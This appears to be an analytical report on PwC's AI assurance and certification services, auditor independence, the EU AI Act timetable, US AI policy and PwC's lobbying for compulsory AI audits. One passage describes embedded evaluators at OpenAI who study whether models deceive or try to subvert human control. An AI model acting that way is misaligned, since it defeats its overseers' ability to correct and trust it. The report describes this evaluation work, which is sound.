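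PwC Taiwan received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from SGS, a Swiss testing and certification company. SGS's *PwC Taiwan Achieves ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Certification* (2026), dated 15 June, describes it as the first such certificate SGS had issued in Taiwan. The audit examined how PwC Taiwan governs AI, not how well it advises clients, so it does not support SGS's claim that the certificate "proves" PwC Taiwan has the experience to help Taiwanese companies with their own AI projects. The certificate covers only one member firm, but it is better evidence about that firm than a policy statement because an outside auditor checked whether staff followed the rules.

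### Was PwC first?

PwC called Assurance for AI "first-to-market" when it launched the service in the US. Jennifer Kosar made a narrower claim, that PwC was the first "major professional services firm" to offer "the next evolution" of AI assurance. Her claim is plausible. The Financial Times had reported only a day earlier that Deloitte, EY and PwC were all preparing such services. KPMG announced new AI assurance services, including formal attestation, on 25 September 2025, according to *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025). In November EY was still enhancing its offer, partly by updating its SOC reports, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*.

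Launch dates are only a rough guide, though, because firms can do this work before they give it a name. The broader claim is wrong, because UK government research had already found hundreds of firms in the country supplying some form of AI assurance, although most of it came from AI developers themselves. ANAB, a US accreditation body, had accredited SGS in April 2025 to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 (SGS, 2025).

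PwC Canada claimed only to be the first of the Big Four in North America to offer ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Smaller and more specialised rivals offered it well before PwC Canada did. The SCC had accredited MHM Advisory by September 2025, and Schellman, a US compliance assessor, says it was the first certification body that ANAB accredited for the standard. BSI, the British standards company, says in *ISO/IEC 42001* that it was the first that the UK's accreditation body accredited. BSI also says more than 100 organisations are working with it towards certification.

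An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove that an organisation's AI is trustworthy, and organisations could already get one elsewhere before PwC's February launch. Brenda Vethanayagam of PwC Canada nevertheless said at the launch that "until now" they had no clear, independent way to prove their AI was trustworthy.

### Can PwC be independent?

PwC earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so it has a reason not to discourage them. It also sells other companies' AI products. In May 2024 it agreed to become the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses. If PwC sold a client an AI product and then examined the controls around the client's system that uses it, a critical report could hurt PwC's sales.

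The AICPA requires practitioners to be independent of the party responsible for what they examine. A firm may sell that client other services, but it must not make management's decisions or build the controls it will later examine. A readiness assessment is usually acceptable if the client decides what to change and makes the changes itself. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA's ethics committee issued clearer independence rules for these engagements, effective 15 June 2026. The international ethics code for accountants contains similar restrictions.

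PwC UK says its formal assurance is "distinct from" its advisory services. Separating them is sensible, but different service names aren't enough to keep them separate if one client buys both for the same system. The firm helped write the utility company's AI framework and also reviewed it, which is the kind of overlap the separation should prevent. In its launch announcement, PwC UK doesn't explain how it would check for such cases.

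For ISO/IEC 42001, PwC Canada offers internal audits and help with designing a management system only to clients that it doesn't certify, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001 certification* page. That prevents it from certifying a system while also advising on it. The page doesn't mention a waiting period, so a client might still take advice one year and ask for certification the next. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, treats a gap of at least two years after internal audit work as a safeguard.

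Accountants reply that they are more independent than the alternatives. They need licences and follow published professional standards, while a technology consultancy can call almost anything an "AI audit". This is fair, especially where the main alternative is a developer vouching for its own product. But the argument comes largely from the AICPA and its magazine, which have an interest in winning the work for accountants. Licences and standards also don't remove the most basic conflict of interest, which is that the company being examined usually chooses and pays the examiner.

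### Unsettled criteria

Auditors can check company accounts against detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for AI. The joint paper from the AICPA and CPA Canada lists the lack of suitable criteria as one of the main obstacles to AI assurance. Without such criteria, a word such as "fair" in an assurance conclusion can mean different things to different readers.

Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that vendors first have to work out which AI risks they are trying to control, a step she calls "scope negotiation". This lets a medical software vendor focus on different risks from a travel company, but vendors can also leave out awkward questions. For example, the CV vendor could choose criteria that mention sex but not ethnicity and receive a clean report.

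Practitioners can start from ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Richard Jackson of EY said auditors usually have to supplement such frameworks to suit the system they are assessing. PwC says its reports are "aligned to leading frameworks" but doesn't publish the criteria it uses. Until firms agree on common criteria, a customer can't assume that two vendors with clean reports have met the same requirements.

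### Checking controls and testing models

Shortly before PwC's launch, Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, said none of the Big Four was ready to give "complete assurance" over an AI model. Models change as they take in new data, he said, and don't always react the same way to the same situation. An accounting firm could also face large claims if a product it had vouched for went wrong. PwC's launch doesn't necessarily contradict him, because a conclusion about controls is much easier to support than one about everything a model might do.

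There is still a good case for examining controls. A working control should catch new problems as they appear, whereas a test of a model can be out of date after the next update. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. For example, the risk can depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model.

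But Apollo Research wants evaluators to examine the models as well, and from inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four "embedded assessors", according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look at whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether models try to do so when OpenAI uses them internally, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

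Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project, which allow a comparison with PwC's products.

| | PwC AI Risk Report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and controls around an AI system | An organisation's management system for AI | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, and a handful of its models |
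| Yardstick | Criteria agreed for the engagement | The ISO standard | Transluce's own research methods |
| Payment | The client pays | The client pays | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Readers | The client and the intended users | Anyone can see the certificate, but usually not the full audit report | The public gets a report with possible redactions, and an OpenAI board committee gets all of it |

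The research evaluators will see evidence that a review of controls could miss, including the models' raw written reasoning. But OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, can ask for redactions and won't let it publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

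If a client withholds records that a practitioner needs, accountants' standards require the practitioner to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Transluce has no such rule, but it plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings.

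## What PwC says about AI rules in the EU and the US

PwC firms write about AI rules mostly to advise clients on what a law requires and how to prepare for it, usually without taking a position on whether the law is good. Less often, they tell governments what the rules should be. PwC's submissions to governments between 2019 and 2023 reveal more about what it wants.

### The EU AI Act and its timetable

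The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and treats others as high-risk, including recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. The main requirement for chatbots and image generators is transparency, such as telling users they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems, such as spam filters, are subject to few or no requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT.

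Providers of high-risk systems, the organisations that develop them or sell them under their own name, have the heaviest duties. A provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make sure people can oversee it. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it.

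The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cooley says the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The main dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

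| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
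| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### Preparing one system

PwC firms give broadly similar advice. They tell companies to find out which AI systems they use, work out which rules cover them, make people responsible for them and keep evidence that the controls work. If an Irish company buys the CV-screening software from the earlier examples, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer.

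The company first needs an inventory of its AI, which PwC US calls a "critical first step" in *What America's AI plan means for cyber and risk leaders* (2025). It should include AI that the company buys as well as AI that it builds. The company can't wait until 2027 to make one, because some uses of AI are already illegal. For example, the EU's AI Act has generally banned systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, and the recruitment department might have bought video-interview software that does this.

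PwC US tells companies to classify AI systems by sensitivity, criticality and exposure. This is useful for security, but it doesn't determine how the Act treats a system. A bank's fraud detector may be critical to the bank without being high-risk under the Act, while a cheap tool that filters CVs is high-risk because it affects who gets a job. Other laws can also apply. PwC's *Trustworthy AI*, a white paper apparently from PwC Germany that predates the Omnibus, points to privacy law for sensitive training data and to separate rules for medical devices and self-driving vehicles.

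The company then needs named owners. PwC Ireland recommends oversight across the three lines of defence. The Act specifically requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the competence, training and authority to do it. Here that could mean a recruiter who can overrule the software and has enough time to read the CVs it rejected. The vendor stays responsible for the design, but the company would take on the provider's duties if it put its own name on the software or changed it substantially.

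The evidence would include the vendor's instructions, records of when recruiters overruled the software, and the notices telling applicants that the company uses it. The company must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. PwC Ireland offers to test clients' models for performance, fairness and explainability, which would add evidence about the software's behaviour. But testing for ethnic bias requires data on applicants' ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the use of that data. The Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so testing may become easier.

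None of these steps requires an outside auditor. The Act lets vendors of recruitment software assess their own compliance before selling the software, although regulators can investigate later. It also does not require the vendors' customers to ask for an assurance report.

### How far ISO/IEC 42001 helps

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have done some of the work already, because it should have assigned roles and assessed risks. But the certificate covers the company's management system, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to each AI system. Even with a certificate, the CV vendor would be breaking the law once the duties begin if it had never written the required technical documentation. A company can also choose which parts of its business to certify, and might leave out recruitment.

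The standard also gives an organisation more freedom to decide how much risk to accept, whereas the Act sets minimum requirements to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

If a provider follows a "harmonised" European standard, regulators presume that its AI system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 came from outside that process, so certification to it does not by itself create this presumption.

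### PwC US on federal and state policy

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, with more than 90 policy measures meant to speed up AI development, build infrastructure and counter foreign rivals. PwC US explained the plan to security and risk executives in August. It mainly advised companies to strengthen their own security and controls while the federal government eased regulation.

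PwC US mostly described the plan without judging it, but it presented the deregulation favourably. It wrote, "Deregulation doesn't mean a lack of oversight", and called the change a move towards "rationalized regulation". The measures it listed included repealing rules that hinder AI, reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. These could well reduce oversight, at least by government.

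PwC US advised companies to give AI agents identities separate from those of human staff, rehearse their response to incidents such as someone gaining unauthorised access to a model, and set rules for using open-source models. It reminded multinationals that the EU and China still regulate AI. It also told companies that sell AI-enabled services to the government to make model providers certify that they will meet the plan's demand for "unbiased" service. Such a certificate may help in a dispute, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves after the seller has added its own data and instructions.

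PwC US also wanted companies to improve their controls before federal guidance was final, arguing that early movers would be "best positioned" to meet it. This argument is weaker because PwC US expected the government to narrow the scope of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so a company that moved early could build controls that nobody ends up requiring. Existing law is a better reason to act. Even TechNet, a technology industry group that opposes broad AI restrictions, pointed out in 2023 that laws against discrimination in housing, jobs and lending already apply to AI.

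PwC US advised companies to watch for signs that federal law would override state AI laws (federal preemption), especially in healthcare and banking. This soon became more pressing, as President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House set out a framework for federal legislation in March 2026. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so a company that stopped complying because of the order would be taking a risk unless Congress or a court had overridden that law.

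Local rules can also be stricter than the EU's on outside checks. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to tell applicants about them and to get an independent bias audit. An employer there may therefore need an outside auditor for CV software that the vendor could assess itself under the AI Act.

### What PwC has asked governments for

In 2019 PwC US told NIST that the country needed unambiguous standards for "all AI solutions", so that evaluators could certify systems as "trustworthy". PwC did not say whether certification should be compulsory. Much of its short submission described its framework and the toolkit it was about to launch.

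In June 2020 PwC's central company answered a European Commission consultation on behalf of the whole network, while the Commission was considering the rules that became the AI Act. PwC supported a risk-based approach and suggested following the example of banks, which sort their models into tiers by possible harm to consumers, financial importance and regulatory risk. It doubted that human oversight was feasible everywhere, citing automated bidding for online advertisements. Until the EU had regulated facial recognition and similar technology in public places, PwC wanted it used there only for public safety and with the EU's explicit authorisation, unless people knew about it and had a choice.

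On outside checks, PwC said only that companies could "voluntarily engage" accredited independent parties to give assurance against a recognised framework. It warned that voluntary labels for lower-risk AI might give consumers a false sense of safety, and said the market had little appetite for compulsory ones. But it wanted clear requirements partly to limit the risk that a system would not be "attestable", meaning that an assurance provider could not reach a conclusion about it. It also preferred incentives for evaluating risks "at the process level" over evaluating each model. Process-level evaluation is close to the work on controls that PwC now sells. The letter named Anand Rao as its contact, almost four years before he publicly called for government regulation.

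By 2023 PwC was making a stronger case for assurance. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had asked how to hold AI developers and users accountable. PwC recommended financial reporting as the "gold standard", according to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024). A company's managers would state that its AI complied with a framework, and a third party would give assurance on that statement. According to NTIA's full report, PwC also objected to using the word "audit" without reference to accepted standards, because readers can't tell how much work the auditor did.

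*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), which PwC Australia sent to the Australian government that July, repeats some of the American comment almost word for word but is clearer about what should be compulsory. It proposes mandatory governance principles for AI, with independently assured reports from the managers responsible for higher-risk systems. It also calls for a well-resourced regulator that can issue binding rulings, and suggests that small companies in lower-risk fields could be exempt.

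Several details would suit PwC. AI auditors would need professional licences and extensive attestation experience, which large accounting firms already have. The government might also fund accountants and tax agents to teach small businesses about AI governance. PwC Australia cited PwC's own survey of investors about environmental and social reporting as evidence that assurance builds confidence. It also suggested putting a "trust icon" on AI systems to show users at a glance how reliable they are. It did not address the false sense of safety that PwC had warned the EU about in 2020.

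PwC Australia made these proposals during a scandal over confidential government tax plans. A former partner had learned of the plans while advising the government and shared them with colleagues, and the firm used the information to win clients. The scandal is a good reason for governments to be careful when a firm both helps to shape rules and sells help with them, though it doesn't make PwC Australia's AI proposals wrong.

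### Should outside audits be compulsory?

The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the auditors of US public companies, also lobbied for assurance. It proposed safety standards for AI and periodic independent assurance that companies comply with them. The Center says its letter doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any particular firm, so PwC may not share its position.

The Center's model was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and, at many companies, requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. The Center credited the law with making accounts more reliable, and cited research suggesting that audit firms are better than engineers or consultants at finding errors in sustainability reports. It expected similar benefits for AI but had no direct evidence of them.

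The comparison with finance is useful but incomplete. Sarbanes-Oxley followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. The law limited the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and created the PCAOB to inspect auditors. Copying only the audit requirement would leave out these safeguards against bad auditors. NTIA's summary of the ideas it received included a similar oversight board for AI audits.

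TechNet (2023), whose members include leading AI developers, told NTIA that compulsory third-party audits were premature. It said there was no established way to credential AI auditors, and that some developers' internal audits were far better than anything outsiders offered. Forcing companies to open their systems too early could expose trade secrets, create security risks and produce inaccurate audits.

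TechNet also has an interest, because its members would face the audits. Its point about credentials was fair in 2023 but is weaker now that ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. The lack of agreed criteria for judging individual models is still a good reason for caution. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about internal audits, and even a very good internal team works for the company it examines.

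In March 2024 NTIA recommended compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems, where regulators had the legal authority. The US Chamber of Commerce had estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but NTIA thought the cost manageable. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who objected that businesses should hire engineers rather than "more auditors and lawyers". The new administration's 2025 Action Plan favoured lighter regulation.

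### Telling sound advice from self-interest

PwC can make money whether AI rules are strict or weak. Compulsory audits would create customers for its assurance reports. When the US government promised fewer rules, PwC US told companies to invest more in their own controls. PwC Ireland promises clients that preparing for regulation will give them "a distinct competitive edge". Companies have reason to be wary of an adviser that recommends more governance whether rules are getting stricter or looser.

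The advice can still be right. A biased CV-screening model harms applicants and can expose an employer to discrimination claims under either kind of regime. The inventory is also useful under almost any rules, and a company can often make one without hiring PwC.

A good adviser would link each recommended control to a specific legal duty or harm and tell the client what it can postpone or leave out. The Irish company's adviser should say that the inventory is urgent, that the high-risk duties for recruitment don't begin until December 2027, and that the law accepts the vendor's own assessment. The adviser should recommend paying for an assurance report only if someone will rely on it and a cheaper check wouldn't be enough.

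PwC's proposals to governments need a different test because the public would bear some of the cost. Evidence that independently assured AI systems fail less often or less seriously than similar unassured systems would support compulsory checks much better than a survey of investors' confidence. Governments could also ask whether qualified examiners from outside accounting would be allowed to compete for the work, and who would inspect the auditors.
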